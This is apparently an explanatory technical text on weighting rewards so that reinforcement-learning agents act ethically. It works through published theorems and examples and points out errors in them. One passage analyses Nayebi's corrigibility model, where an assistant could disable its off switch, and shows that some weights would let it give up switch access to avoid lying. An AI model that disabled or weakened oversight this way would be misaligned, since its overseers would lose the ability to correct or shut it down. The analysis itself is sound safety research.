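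Designers can search for the weight instead of calculating it. In the approximate embedding that Mayoral-Macau describes, the designer first trains a reference policy using an algorithm that ranks the objectives directly. The designer then trains agents at different weights with deep reinforcement learning, which replaces the table of values with a neural network, and looks for a nearly minimal weight at which they behave as ethically as the reference policy. This search is simple in principle because, by the theorem, every weight above the threshold works and none below it does. *An approximate embedding for designing ethical reinforcement learning environments* (Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, 2025) develops the method for several agents. But neural networks don't reliably find optimal policies, so the proof that supports the exact weight doesn't cover a weight found this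 way.

### Why two policies are enough

The 2022 algorithm replaces the list of inequalities with a single comparison for each starting state. It uses only the two vectors on the hull with the highest ethical values, the ethical-optimal one and the "second-best" one.

This works because each policy's score, plotted against the weight, is a straight line that starts at the policy's individual value and has a slope equal to its ethical value. As the weight grows, steeper lines overtake flatter ones, so each policy on the hull has the highest score in turn, in order of increasing ethical value. The last change is from the second-best policy to the ethical-optimal one, and the threshold is the weight at which their lines cross.

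Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues prove this as a theorem in the companion paper, though they assert one step without giving the reason. Suppose the ethical-optimal policy scores higher than the second-best one at some weight w. The second-best policy is on the hull, so it is optimal at some smaller weight, where it scores at least as high as every policy with a lower ethical value. Raising the weight from there to w adds more to its score than to theirs, so it scores higher than they do at w. The ethical-optimal policy therefore scores higher than all of these policies at w.

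The second-best policy must come from the hull, not from the full set of policies. Suppose the shopping robot had one more option, with an individual value of 4.5 and an ethical value of −1. This option would have the second-highest ethical value, and comparing it with always paying would give a threshold of 0.5/1 = 0.5. But at a weight of 0.6, the robot would still score 6.8 by stealing when the queue is long and only 4 by always paying. The extra option isn't optimal at any weight, so it can't be used to find the weight at which the last switch happens.

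The comparison also has to exclude stochastic policies. Hayes and colleagues point out that the convex hull often contains infinitely many policies when stochastic ones are allowed. A robot that usually pays but occasionally switches to stealing in long queues can get arbitrarily close to an ethical value of 0 without reaching it, so no policy would be second-best. Excluding these mixtures does no harm. Compared with always paying, a policy that switches with probability q gains 4q in individual value and loses 2q in ethical value, so the ratio is 2 for all of them.

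### The Public Civility Game

The group's standard example is the Public Civility Game, the rubbish-and-bin environment from the previous section. A second agent starts in the next cell and walks to its own goal. The learning agent can move forward, left or right, and can push the rubbish in the same three directions when the rubbish is in front of it.

In the 2021 version, the individual reward is 20 for reaching the goal and −1 for every other step. The normative reward is −10 for throwing the rubbish at the other agent, and the evaluative reward is 10 for pushing it into the bin. The partial hull contains three policies. The Unethical policy gets the rubbish out of the way without regard for the other agent. The Regimented policy obeys the norm against hitting the other agent but doesn't use the bin. The Ethical policy takes the rubbish to the bin.

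| Policy | Individual value | Normative value | Evaluative value | Sum at w = 0.1 | Sum at w = 0.5 | Sum at w = 0.71 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unethical | 4.67 | −10 | 0 | 3.67 | −0.33 | −2.43 |
| Regimented | 2.27 | 0 | 0 | 2.27 | 2.27 | 2.27 |
| Ethical | 0.59 | 0 | 2.4 | 0.83 | 1.79 | 2.29 |

One can reconstruct where these values come from, using the discount factor of 0.7 that the group reports for its learning runs. An agent that reaches the goal on its fourth step loses 1 point on each of the first three and then gains 20, which is worth

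$$-1-0.7-0.7^2+20\times 0.7^3=4.67$$

Arriving on the fifth step gives 2.27, and arriving on the sixth gives 0.59, so the individual values are consistent with routes of four, five and six steps. The evaluative value of 2.4 is 10 × 0.7⁴, the value of using the bin on the fifth step. The normative value of −10 is undiscounted, as expected if the agent throws the rubbish on its first step.

The lead changes twice as the weight rises. The Unethical and Regimented policies tie when

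$$4.67-10w=2.27,\qquad w=\frac{2.40}{10}=0.24$$

and the Regimented and Ethical policies tie when

$$2.27=0.59+2.4w,\qquad w=\frac{1.68}{2.4}=0.7$$

The proof's formula gives the same threshold. Compared with the Ethical policy, the Unethical policy has an advantage of 4.08 and a shortfall of 12.4, a ratio of 0.33. The Regimented policy has an advantage of 1.68 and a shortfall of 2.4, a ratio of 0.7. The weight must exceed the larger ratio, so the group chooses 0.71. The Regimented policy also has the second-highest ethical value on the hull, 0 against −10 for the Unethical policy, so the 2022 shortcut would have given the threshold by comparing only the Regimented and Ethical policies.

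In this example, the worst behaviour is the easier one to deter. A designer adjusting the weight by hand might try 0.5, see that rubbish no longer hits anyone, and stop. The agent would still not use the bin, and without the calculation the designer might not know that a higher weight would change its behaviour again.

### The learning experiment

Both the companion paper and the 2022 paper report results for an agent trained in the redesigned game. The agent used Q-learning with a learning rate of 0.8, a discount factor of 0.7 and an ε-greedy rule, which usually picks the action with the highest estimated value but sometimes picks one at random.

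After 5,000 iterations, the agent had learned the Ethical policy and took the rubbish to the bin on its way to the goal. Its values settled in fewer than 1,500 episodes at 0.59 for the individual objective and 2.4 for the ethical one, which are exactly the values computed beforehand.

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues say that they expected this result, since the theorem guarantees that every optimal policy is ethical-optimal and Q-learning converges to an optimal policy if it trains for long enough. The experiment therefore checks that the parts of the method work together in one very small environment, but it is not independent evidence that the method would work in a larger one. At a weight of 0.71, the Ethical policy is only about 0.02 points ahead of the Regimented one. A later section covers how much learning error that lead can tolerate.

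### The weight depends on the units

An ethical weight can only be interpreted relative to the scale of the rewards. Dividing all the ethical rewards by 10 makes every ethical shortfall ten times smaller, so the threshold becomes ten times larger. Multiplying the individual rewards by 100, as in the earlier change from euros to cents, multiplies the threshold by 100. A weight of 7 in one environment therefore doesn't mean that ethics counts for more there than in an environment with a weight of 0.7.

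The 2022 paper makes such a change by using a one-point scale, on which hitting the other agent gives −1 instead of −10 and using the bin gives 1 instead of 10. The second agent also has a 50% chance of standing still at the start, as in the companion paper. With these changes, the hull contains the following values.

| Policy | Individual value | Ethical value | Sum at w = 0.71 | Sum at w = 7.1 |
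|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unethical | 4.67 | −0.5 | 4.32 | 1.12 |
| Regimented | 1.43 | 0.12 | 1.52 | 2.28 |
| Ethical | 0.59 | 0.24 | 0.76 | 2.29 |

An ethical value of −0.5 fits an agent whose throw hits the other agent half the time. The Regimented values are the averages of two outcomes, arriving on the fifth step without using the bin (2.27 and 0) and arriving on the sixth after using it (0.59 and 0.24). This agent apparently throws the rubbish aside when it can do so safely and otherwise takes it to the bin. That halves both its advantage over the Ethical policy and its shortfall, so the random start has no effect on the threshold. The change of scale does, and the threshold is now

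$$w=\frac{1.43-0.59}{0.24-0.12}=\frac{0.84}{0.12}=7$$

The 2022 paper accordingly recommends a weight of 7.1, but its section on learning gives the reward function as R₀ + 0.71(R_N + R_E). With a weight of 0.71, on the paper's own scale, the Unethical policy would score 4.32, the Regimented policy 1.52 and the Ethical policy 0.76, so an agent that learned perfectly would throw the rubbish regardless of whom it hit.

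This appears to be an error in the text and probably not in the experiment. The same section reports that the agent's ethical value settled at 2.4, but the maximum on the new scale is 0.24. The weight, settings and results all match the run in the companion paper, where the ethical rewards are 10 and −10 and a weight of 0.71 is correct. The group most likely carried over the description of that run without converting the numbers. A replication should use a weight of 0.71 with rewards of 10 and −10, or 7.1 with rewards of 1 and −1.

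The weight also depends on the discount factor, and this is easier to overlook. In the 2021 game, the Ethical policy takes one step more than the Regimented one. On its fifth step it loses 1 point instead of gaining 20, and it gains the 20 a step later, when they are worth 20γ. The same step earns 10 points for using the bin. For these two routes the weight must therefore satisfy

$$w>\frac{20-(-1+20\gamma)}{10}=\frac{21-20\gamma}{10}$$

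With γ = 0.7, this again gives 0.7. With γ = 0.9 it gives 0.3, because an agent with a higher γ gives less weight to the delay. With γ = 0.5 it gives 1.1, which is above the published environment's weight of 0.71, so an agent that learned perfectly there would settle on the Regimented policy and leave the bin unused.

This qualifies the practical argument for embedding. Mayoral-Macau writes that any third party who trains an agent in such an environment will consistently obtain aligned policies, but that holds only if the third party keeps the discount factor the designer used to compute the weight. Dargasz's restatement lists the discount factor as part of the environment, so the claim holds under that definition. In practice, however, the discount factor is a setting of the learning algorithm, as it is in the group's own Q-learning run, and the agent's owner can change it without changing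 the reward.

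## Ranking several moral values

The theorem in the previous section covers one moral value at a time, such as honesty or civility. Most codes of ethics contain several, and they can conflict. For example, a robot that flatters a customer may be kind but dishonest. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for guaranteeing alignment with multiple values*, a 2023 workshop paper by Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, extends the method to any number of ranked values.

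### Value systems

A value system is a set of moral values with a total order, which ranks every value against every other. A society supplies the values and their order. The designer then adds the agent's own task as another value, called achievement after one of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic human values.

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues never allow achievement to be the top-ranked value. They cite the maxim that the end doesn't justify the means, and say that achievement should rank below higher ethical standards such as avoiding harm. Their formal rule is weaker than this. It only requires some other value to rank above achievement, so a designer may choose the order honesty, achievement, kindness.

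Each moral value has its own reward, which is positive for praiseworthy actions, negative for blameworthy ones and zero for the rest. A policy is ethical if its value vector is best in the lexicographic order that the value system sets. This definition replaces the 2022 requirement of zero penalties and maximum praise, and it gives different results in several of the earlier cases.

The shop with the faulty till now has an ethical policy, which is the best of the policies that steal least. In the insulin case, the agent calls a doctor if honesty ranks above care for the patient, and steals if care ranks above honesty. A designer can also settle the choice between going to the dinner and saving the drowning child by ranking the protection of life above keeping promises.

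The order also affects how much good the agent has to do. If kindness ranks above achievement, the shopping robot may still never get home, because there is always another customer to help. If kindness ranks below achievement, the robot helps only when helping doesn't set back its task at all. Neither order lets the robot weigh the length of a delay against the size of a favour.

Dropping the zero-penalty condition combines praise and blame for the same value into one total, so if a theft scores −1 and handing in a wallet scores 0.8, handing in two wallets outweighs one theft. The robot may therefore steal something if that is the only way to reach the wallets. A designer can prevent this by treating the norms of honesty and its praiseworthy acts as separate values and ranking the norms higher.

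### From two objectives to any number

The existence proof works by induction. The previous section showed that suitable weights exist for two ranked objectives. Suppose they also exist for any ranking of n − 1 objectives. Given n objectives, set aside the highest-ranked one, Rₙ, find weights w′ for the others, and add those others together. Two rewards remain:

$$\big(w'_1R_1+\dots+w'_{n-1}R_{n-1},\; R_n\big)$$

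The two-objective result then supplies a weight for Rₙ that puts it above the combined reward.

As printed, this step has a gap because it omits the set of policies among which the weights w′ have to work. Consider three policies, with value 3 ranked highest, then value 2, then value 1.

| Policy | Value 1 | Value 2 | Value 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| C | 3 | 0 | 5 |

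The ranking selects B, which ties with C on value 3 and beats it on value 2. Without value 3, weights of 1 and 0.5 on values 1 and 2 give combined scores of 5 for A, 0.5 for B and 3 for C. A has the most of value 2 and correctly scores highest, so these weights meet the induction hypothesis. When value 3 is included again, the ranking eliminates A. But B and C tie on value 3, so C's combined score is higher than B's whatever weight value 3 is given.

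The fix is to choose the lower weights by comparing only the policies that are best on the top objective. For B to score higher than C, the weight on value 2 must exceed 3. With a weight of 4, the combined scores are 40 for A, 4 for B and 3 for C. For B to score higher than A as well, the weight on value 3 must exceed (40 − 4)/5 = 7.2. With a weight of 8, the totals are 40 for A, 44 for B and 43 for C, so B scores highest.

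The induction still works with this restriction. Keeping only the actions in each state that are optimal for the top objective leaves a smaller finite environment with n − 1 objectives to rank, and the induction hypothesis applies to it. The theorem is therefore correct, although its published proof is incomplete. The algorithm built on the theorem doesn't use the faulty step, since it compares the ethical policy with every other policy on the convex hull.

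Usually many sets of weights select the lexicographic optimum. *Weight Certificates for Convex Multi-Objective MPC* (2026) explains why for model predictive control, in which a controller repeatedly computes the best plan for the near future. It shows that the lexicographic optimum is a corner of the set of attainable cost vectors. If that set has flat sides, the weights that select the corner form a cone with a nonempty interior. The value vectors attainable in a finite MDP also form a flat-sided set, so a designer whose weights lie well inside the cone can change any of them slightly without changing the best policy.

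### Four actions and three sets of weights

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues illustrate the ranking with an example that has one state and four actions. Value 3 ranks highest, then value 1, then value 2. The last three columns of the table give the weighted sums, with the weights listed in the order of values 1, 2 and 3.

| Action | Value 1 | Value 2 | Value 3 | (10, 1, 100) | (3, 1, 4) | (1, 1, 1) |
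|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₃ | 4 | 3 | 8 | 843 | 47 | 15 |
| a₂ | 1 | −2 | 8 | 808 | 33 | 7 |
| a₄ | 5 | 3 | 2 | 253 | 26 | 10 |
| a₁ | 5 | 4 | −1 | −46 | 15 | 8 |

The rows are in lexicographic order. Actions a₃ and a₂ tie on value 3, and a₃ ranks higher because it scores better on value 1. The paper gives two solutions, the weights (10, 1, 100) and the smaller weights (3, 1, 4), and both reproduce the whole order.

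Equal weights, which the paper doesn't mention, also make a₃ the best action, but they put a₂ last instead of second. They still solve the embedding problem, which concerns only the best policy. If values 1 and 2 each have a weight of 1, any weight above 2/9 on value 3 is enough to make a₃ best. The highest-ranked value can therefore have the smallest weight, so a reader can't infer the ranking from the weights.

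### Finding the weights with a linear program

With one ethical weight, the designer only had to find the largest ratio. With several, the weights that work depend on each other, so Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues use linear programming, a standard method for minimising a weighted sum subject to linear inequalities. As before, their algorithm starts by computing the relevant part of the convex hull, P, and picking out the ethical policy, π\*, which is now the first in lexicographic order. It then solves this program for the weights w:

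$$\begin{aligned}
\text{minimise}\quad & w\cdot V^{\pi^*}(s_0)\\
\text{subject to}\quad & w\cdot V^{\pi^*}(s_0)\ \ge\ w\cdot V^{\pi}(s_0)+\epsilon \quad\text{for every other }\pi\in P\\
& w_i>0 \ \text{for every } i,\qquad w_a=1
\end{aligned}$$

Here s₀ is the starting state, and ε is a small positive margin that rules out ties. The weight on achievement, wₐ, stays at 1 so that the agent's task reward doesn't change. If the agent can start in several states, the designer repeats the inequalities for each one and minimises the average over them.

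The quantity to minimise is the total weighted reward that the ethical policy earns. The paper assumes that ethical rewards cost the designer something and aims for the smallest possible weights. In the four-action example this works. If value 2 is achievement, the program minimises 4w₁ + 3 + 8w₃, which pushes w₁ towards 0 and w₃ towards 1/9. (Since w₁ has to be positive but has no smallest permitted value, a solver needs a small lower limit.)

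But a policy's total reward can fall as the weights grow, so it isn't a reliable measure of their size. Suppose that always paying in the shop with the faulty till has an individual value of 4 and an ethical value of −0.5. The program then minimises 4 − 0.5w, which is −1 at w = 10 and −46 at w = 100. Raising the weight on the top-ranked value never violates an inequality, because no policy does better on that value than the ethical one. The program therefore has no minimum, and a solver would report that the problem is unbounded.

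### The autonomous car

The paper's main example is a car on a small grid. The car can move up, left or right at a speed of 0, 1 or 2 cells per step. Two pedestrians walk the streets, choose crossings at random and sometimes stop for a step at one spot. The car gains 14 achievement points for reaching its destination and loses 1 for each step that doesn't reach it. It also loses 10 safety points for running into a pedestrian and 10 comfort points for driving over a bumpy area. Safety ranks first, comfort second and achievement last.

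The hull contains 14 policies. The ethical policy has the value vector (6, 0, 0), where the first component is achievement, so the car arrives without hitting anyone or driving over a bump. The policy that is best for achievement alone has the vector (10, −20, −7.5). These figures are consistent with undiscounted totals if the car takes eight steps before arriving under the ethical policy and four under the other.

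The paper is inconsistent about which of the other two numbers is safety. Its definition of the reward vector puts comfort second and safety third, but its discussion of the results treats the second number, −20, as safety. The definition is more plausible because bumps stay in place, so their penalties would add up to a multiple of 10, whereas the penalties from random encounters with pedestrians can average −7.5.

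Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues report the weights (1, 0.75, 0.55). With these, the ethical policy scores 6 and the selfish one scores

$$10-20\times 0.75-7.5\times 0.55=-9.125$$

Even a weight of 0.15 on both moral values would bring the selfish policy's score down to 5.875, below 6, so that policy doesn't determine how large the weights have to be. As in the Public Civility Game, small weights are enough to deter the worst behaviour, and larger ones are needed to deter policies that misbehave less.

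The program doesn't single out the reported weights, however. For any weights with wₐ = 1, the quantity it minimises is

$$1\times 6+w_c\times 0+w_s\times 0=6$$

Here w_c and w_s are the weights on comfort and safety. Multiplying the two moral weights by 100 would give (1, 75, 55), which also satisfies every inequality and gives 6. The weights found therefore depend on the solver, as they do whenever the designer expresses the moral values as penalties and the agent can avoid them all. Minimising the sum of the weights would be a simple correction and would also solve the problem with the faulty till.

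An agent trained with Q-learning on the combined reward settled at (6, 0, 0), as the theorem predicts. But this environment hardly tests a ranking of moral values, because one policy has the highest possible value on both safety and comfort. A designer who put comfort above safety would obtain the same policy. Since the two values don't conflict, each weight only has to make up for lost achievement, so safety can have the smaller weight (0.55 against 0.75, if the components are in the order of the definition).

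*Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2026) is a longer version, published in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in February 2026 with three more authors. It keeps the combination of multi-objective learning and linear programming, the car example and the synthetic cost study. According to the abstract, the ethical behaviour in the car example also differs with the order of the values. With the 2023 numbers, the behaviour could change only if achievement moved up a place. For instance, under the order safety, achievement, comfort, the car would drive over a bump whenever that saved time without endangering anyone.

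The title has also changed, from "guaranteeing alignment" to "provably incentivising alignment". The new wording fits an optimality guarantee better, but the abstract still says the agent is sure to learn aligned behaviour.

### The cost of each further value

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues used Walkroom, a generator of artificial environments, to measure how the computing time grows. Each environment is a grid with one dimension per objective, and each step along a dimension brings a penalty on the corresponding objective. The agent has to reach one of several goals while moving as little as possible along the dimensions that rank highest. The group tested all 64 combinations of 2 to 9 objectives and grid sizes from 2 to 9, with 10 runs for each.

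Computing the hull takes almost all of the average running time at grid size 7 on a 12-core machine with 64 GB of memory.

| Objectives | States | Hull time in seconds | Increase over the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2,401 | 5.78 | |
| 5 | 16,807 | 48.83 | 8.4 times |
| 6 | 117,649 | 695.98 | 14.3 times |
| 7 | 823,543 | 17,272 | 24.8 times |

Each added objective multiplies the number of states by 7 and the computation time by more than 7, and the factor for time grows with each objective. The last row took about 4.8 hours. If an eighth objective multiplied the time by only 25, the computation would take about five days. Half of the 64 combinations finished within 10 seconds, and 13 took longer than 10 hours.

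The study doesn't fully separate the effect of more objectives from that of more states, because in Walkroom both increase together. With three objectives, the largest grid has only 729 states. For Four-Room, a test environment with three objectives and almost 700,000 states, the paper therefore uses the seven-objective result to estimate a running time of five hours. This is probably too high, but it comes from a different environment, and the running time also depends on how many policies the hull contains. Walkroom is also limited as a test of the whole method because all its rewards are penalties, so the linear program can be unbounded whenever every goal requires a step along the top-ranked dimension.

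Seven ranked values are enough for many applications, but a grid of under a million states is small for a robot or a car. The group's approximate embedding is meant for larger environments, but *Automated Ethical Design of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Environments* (Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues) develops it for only one moral value.

### Who chooses the order

Once the hull is known, the designer can change the order of the values by sorting the hull again and solving another linear program, because the hull contains the best policy for every possible ranking. In the largest case in the table, these two steps took about 0.013 seconds together. Seven values can be ranked in 4,320 ways without putting achievement first, so a designer could compute the policies for all these rankings in about a minute and show people what each would lead to.

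That would help because people often don't have a fixed ranking, a difficulty the formal definition doesn't address. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues note that ethicists treat the four standard principles of bioethics (autonomy, beneficence, non-maleficence and justice) as equally important at first, and rank them only for a particular application.

AIhub's *Designing value-aligned autonomous vehicles* (2025) describes a proposal to specify the value priorities under which a vehicle may drive itself, in addition to where and when. Safety might always rank above comfort, but arriving on time may matter more than saving fuel on the way to an important meeting and less on a leisure trip. A designer can compute separate weights for each kind of trip. But if the purpose of the trip changes on the way, neither set of weights comes with a proof that covers the whole journey.

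Designers can also leave the values unranked. Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and Sabater-Mir (2025), in *Bridging the Gap between Value Alignment and Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, study how an organisation such as a fire department can write protocols that respect several values. They consider it difficult to define a function that captures the organisation's preferences between values, so their process computes the whole Pareto front and lets the decision-makers pick a protocol from it.

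The front includes compromises that no ranking selects. In the shopping example, stealing only when the queue is long is on the front, but it is not the best policy under either ranking, whether honesty or the task comes first. A compromise may be what everyone wants when firefighters have to balance teamwork against professionalism, but the purpose of ranking in the shopping example was to exclude theft.

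### Weights from bounds instead of a hull

Researchers outside the group also use weights to put safety objectives ahead of a task. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) does this for corrigibility, which means that an AI system lets people correct it or shut it down. It models a game in which an assistant can act at once and disable its off switch, propose an action and wait for a human's approval, or shut itself down. The human and the assistant may each know things the other doesn't.

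The assistant has five rewards, which Nayebi calls utility heads. From highest to lowest, they cover waiting for approval, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and the task. A weighted sum combines them, with weights α₁ to α₅ in descending order that also satisfy three conditions:

$$\alpha_1>\alpha_3+\tfrac12\alpha_4+B\alpha_5,\qquad \alpha_3>\tfrac12\alpha_4+B\alpha_5,\qquad \alpha_4>\frac{2B}{|c_{\min}|}\,\alpha_5$$

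The task reward is at most B in absolute value, so changing an action can raise it by at most 2B. The number c_min, which lies between −1 and 0, acts as the smallest penalty for an irreversible effect. If B = 1, c_min = −0.1 and α₅ = 1, then α₄ must exceed 20, and the weights (34, 23, 22, 21, 1) satisfy all the conditions. Nayebi proves that, under these conditions, every optimal assistant waits for approval, leaves the switch alone, tells the truth and causes no irreversible effects, and pursues the task only within those limits.

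The last condition is a conservative version of the ratio from the previous section. Nayebi divides the largest possible advantage by the smallest possible shortfall, even if they come from different behaviours. For the shopping robot, this gives 6/2 = 3, which is safe but higher than the exact threshold of 2.

This method needs neither a hull, so it avoids the steep growth in computing time, nor a full model of the environment, but its weights can be far too large. If the queue were long on only one trip in a thousand, the smallest shortfall would be 0.01 and the bound would be about 250, while the exact threshold would still be 2. If an ethical shortfall can be arbitrarily small, there is no bound.

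The conditions also don't enforce a complete ranking. The weight on the off switch, α₂, only has to lie between α₁ and α₃. With the weights above, reducing access to the switch by 0.1 loses 2.3 points, while a lie loses 44, because the truthfulness reward drops from 1 to −1. An assistant forced to choose would therefore give up some access to the switch to avoid lying, although the switch ranks higher. This doesn't affect the theorem, because one policy in this game can fully satisfy all four safety objectives, so their order doesn't change the optimal policy, as with the car.

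Nayebi also proves bounds for imperfect assistants. In the single-round game, the probability of a failure is at most Cε, where ε combines the errors in the learned rewards with the errors in planning. C gets smaller as the weights exceed the required minimum by more. With the weights above, C is about 11, so a combined error of 0.01 gives a bound of 11%. Larger weights help only if they don't magnify the errors in the learned rewards by the same factor.

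The extension to many rounds is much weaker than it looks. It requires each of three safety margins, computed from the weights, to exceed

$$\varepsilon_0=\frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\big(\alpha_1+\alpha_2+\alpha_3+\alpha_4+B\alpha_5\big)$$

The margins require α₂, α₃ and α₄ to be larger than ε₀, and α₁ to be larger than 2ε₀. The sum in brackets is therefore more than 5ε₀, and the condition can hold only if 10γ < 1 − γ, so the discount factor γ must be below 1/11. At that level, a reward one step away counts for less than a tenth of an immediate one. Nayebi suggests enlarging the gaps between the weights as γ approaches 1, but that also enlarges ε₀, so no choice of weights removes this limit.

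Even below the limit, the bound on failures soon becomes uninformative because it contains the factor 1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + …, with one term per round. At γ = 0.05, this factor reaches 168,421 after five rounds.

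## What the proofs require of the environment

The existence theorem for ethical weights applies only to finite environments in which an ethical policy exists. To calculate the weights, a designer also needs a full model of the environment, rewards that depend only on what the agent observes, and the right set of starting states. Each of these conditions can fail in simple cases.

### An ethical policy has to exist

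According to *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments*, if we want an agent to behave ethically, it must be possible for the agent to do so. A footnote links this condition to the philosophical principle "ought implies can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do the impossible.

Suppose an agent has two options with the same individual reward. The first breaks a norm but does a lot of good, so its normative value is −1 and its evaluative value is 5. The second breaks no norm and does no good, so both values are 0. As in the insulin case, neither option is best on both norms and praise, so neither is ethical. With one shared weight w, the first option scores 4w more than the second, so raising w widens the gap. Ranking norms above praise selects the second option. Separate weights would also select it if the weight on norms were more than five times the weight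 on praise, but the theorem uses the same weight for both.

"Ought implies can" supports this condition less than the footnote suggests. The agent's only duty is to break no norm, and it can do so by choosing the harmless option. The condition fails because the agent can't also earn the most praise available, but nobody has a duty to earn it.

The 2021 algorithm assumes the condition holds and wouldn't detect that it fails here. The harmless option isn't optimal at any positive weight, so the partial hull contains only the violation. The algorithm searches that hull for the policy that is best on both norms and praise, and would therefore return the violation as ethical-optimal.

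A designer can check the condition beforehand by solving three ordinary MDPs, one for the normative reward, one for the evaluative reward and one for their sum. An ethical policy in the 2021 sense exists exactly when the maximum value for the summed reward equals the maximum normative value plus the maximum evaluative value, because a policy can reach that total only by reaching both maximums. In the example, the maximum for the summed reward is 4 and the separate maximums add up to 5, so no ethical policy exists. The stricter 2022 definition also requires the maximum normative value to be 0.

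The 2023 version for several values doesn't need the condition, because some policy always ranks first in a finite environment.

### States and actions have to be finite

The existence proof divides each unethical policy's individual advantage by its ethical shortfall and takes the largest ratio, which may not exist if there are infinitely many policies.

Suppose a robot in a crowded aisle can choose any speed a from 0 to 1. Its individual reward is a, because it finishes sooner at higher speeds, and its ethical reward is −a², because it disturbs people more. The ranking selects a = 0, the only speed with the highest ethical value. The weighted sum is

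$$a-wa^2,\qquad\text{with its maximum at } a=\frac{1}{2w}\ \text{ for every } w\ge\tfrac12$$

Below a weight of 1/2, full speed is best. Larger weights slow the robot down but never stop it.

| Ethical weight | Best speed | Ethical value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| 10 | 0.05 | −0.0025 |
| 100 | 0.005 | −0.000025 |

The ratio of advantage to shortfall is a/a² = 1/a, which grows without limit as the speed approaches 0. No finite weight exceeds all these ratios, so the embedding problem has no solution here.

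The designer can still make the ethical shortfall small by choosing a large weight. At the best speed, the shortfall is 1/(4w²), so a weight of 50 reduces it to 0.0001. That may be enough when the harm is a slight nuisance, but the guarantee is weaker than the theorem's because the optimal policy is still unethical.

An infinite set of actions doesn't always cause this problem. If the penalty were −a instead of −a², the ratio would be 1 at every speed, and any weight above 1 would stop the robot. A fixed penalty of 1 for moving at all would also stop it with any weight above 1. The squared penalty fails because it is almost flat near 0, so a small enough increase in speed from 0 gains more than it loses, whatever the weight.

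With infinitely many actions, the ranking may have no best option. For example, if the robot has to move at some speed above 0, there is always a slower speed with a higher ethical value, so no policy is ethical.

If the environment has infinitely many states, there may also be no single weight large enough to put the ethical objective first. For example, in an endless series of shops numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, a theft in shop n might gain 1 point and bring a penalty of 1/n. The weight on the penalty has to exceed n to deter theft in shop n, so no single weight deters theft in every shop.

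A designer can give the robot a finite set of choices by allowing only speeds in steps of 0.01. The slowest positive speed then has a ratio of 100, so any weight above 100 stops the robot. With steps of 0.001, the weight must exceed 1,000. The theorem holds at every step size, but smaller steps require larger weights.

Delay can also make an ethical gap tiny. Suppose an action gains 1 point of individual reward now and leads to a 1-point ethical penalty 100 steps later. With a discount factor of 0.9, the penalty is worth about 0.000027 points now, so the ethical weight has to exceed about 37,600 to outweigh the gain. With the discount factor of 0.7 used in the Public Civility Game, the weight has to exceed about 3 × 10¹⁵.

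Such weights cause practical problems because computers store numbers with limited precision. Deep learning software often uses a 32-bit format with about seven significant digits. If the weight is a million and the ethical value is −100, the weighted total is about −100 million, and at that size the format can represent only multiples of 8. A difference of 1 point on the task is lost to rounding, so an ethical-optimal policy could get the same total as an ethical one that does the task slightly worse.

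### The designer has to know the environment

The theorem shows that a suitable weight exists, but the algorithm that finds it takes the whole MOMDP as input, including every transition probability and reward. The designer needs this information to calculate the hull, even though the agent can learn by trial and error without it.

The algorithm has to find an ethical-optimal policy on the hull before it can compute the weight. A designer who controls the agent could install that policy directly, so the redesigned reward is more useful when someone else trains the agent, which is the situation Mayoral-Macau has in mind.

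The weight can also become too low when the environment changes. A weight of 3 is enough in the shop, where the threshold is 2. Suppose the long queues get twice as long in December, so that a theft saves 40 points instead of 20 and still brings a 10-point penalty. The threshold is now 4, so a robot with a weight of 3 gains 10 points by stealing and will start to steal if it continues to learn. An agent that ranks honesty first would still pay, because the ranking doesn't depend on the length of the queue.

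Shakerinava and colleagues consider this kind of independence an advantage of specifying rewards through utility theory. It separates what the designer wants from how the environment works, which helps when the environment is complex or unknown.

A designer without a full model can sometimes use a bound instead, as Nayebi does. If no theft in the shop could save more than 100 points, any weight above 10 would deter all thefts, however the queues varied. But someone has to know that the limit of 100 is correct.

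### Rewards have to depend on what the agent observes

The group's papers define each reward as a function of the current state and action, but many norms concern the past. For example, a shopping robot's state might contain only its position, what it is carrying and the length of the queue. When the robot walks out with an object, its state is the same whether or not it has paid, so the reward function has to penalise both cases or neither.

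The usual solution is to add the missing information to the state, in this case a record of whether the robot has paid. Each yes-or-no record can double the number of states, so a robot that has to keep track of ten promises may need 1,024 times as many. The hull calculation is already slow without the extra states.

The agent must also be able to see the state. In the car example from Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, the car always knows where both pedestrians are, but a parked van might block a real car's view.

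An agent with limited observation may be unable to behave ethically even when the model contains an ethical policy. Suppose a robot finds a bag at the till. If the bag belongs to the customer in front, a norm obliges the robot to hand it over, and if it belongs to someone else, a norm prohibits this. The two cases are equally likely and look identical on the robot's camera. A policy that depends on who owns the bag never breaks a norm, so the model contains an ethical policy. But any policy that relies on the camera breaks a norm half the time, so its normative value is −0.5. No weight on the ethical objective can change this, because the robot lacks the information that the ethical policy uses.

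Other norms concern what an agent is able to do. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, call such tasks modal and give the example "you should always be able to return to the start state". They prove that ordinary reward functions typically can't express them. In a single known shop, a designer could list the positions from which the robot can't return and penalise it for entering them, but would have to make a new list whenever someone moved a shelf.

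### Which starting states count

The weight has to work from every state in which the agent can start, and different starting states can have different thresholds. A robot needs a weight above 0.25 if the queue is short when it starts, and above 2 if the queue is long. If the designer considered only short queues and chose 0.3, a theft during a long queue would still gain 20 − 3 = 17 points.

Including every state in the calculation causes a different problem. In their 2023 proof for two ranked objectives, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues define the weight on the higher-ranked objective as

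$$w_2=\max_s\ \max_{\rho\notin\Pi_2}\ \frac{V_1^{\rho}(s)-V_1^{\pi}(s)}{V_2^{\pi}(s)-V_2^{\rho}(s)}+\epsilon$$

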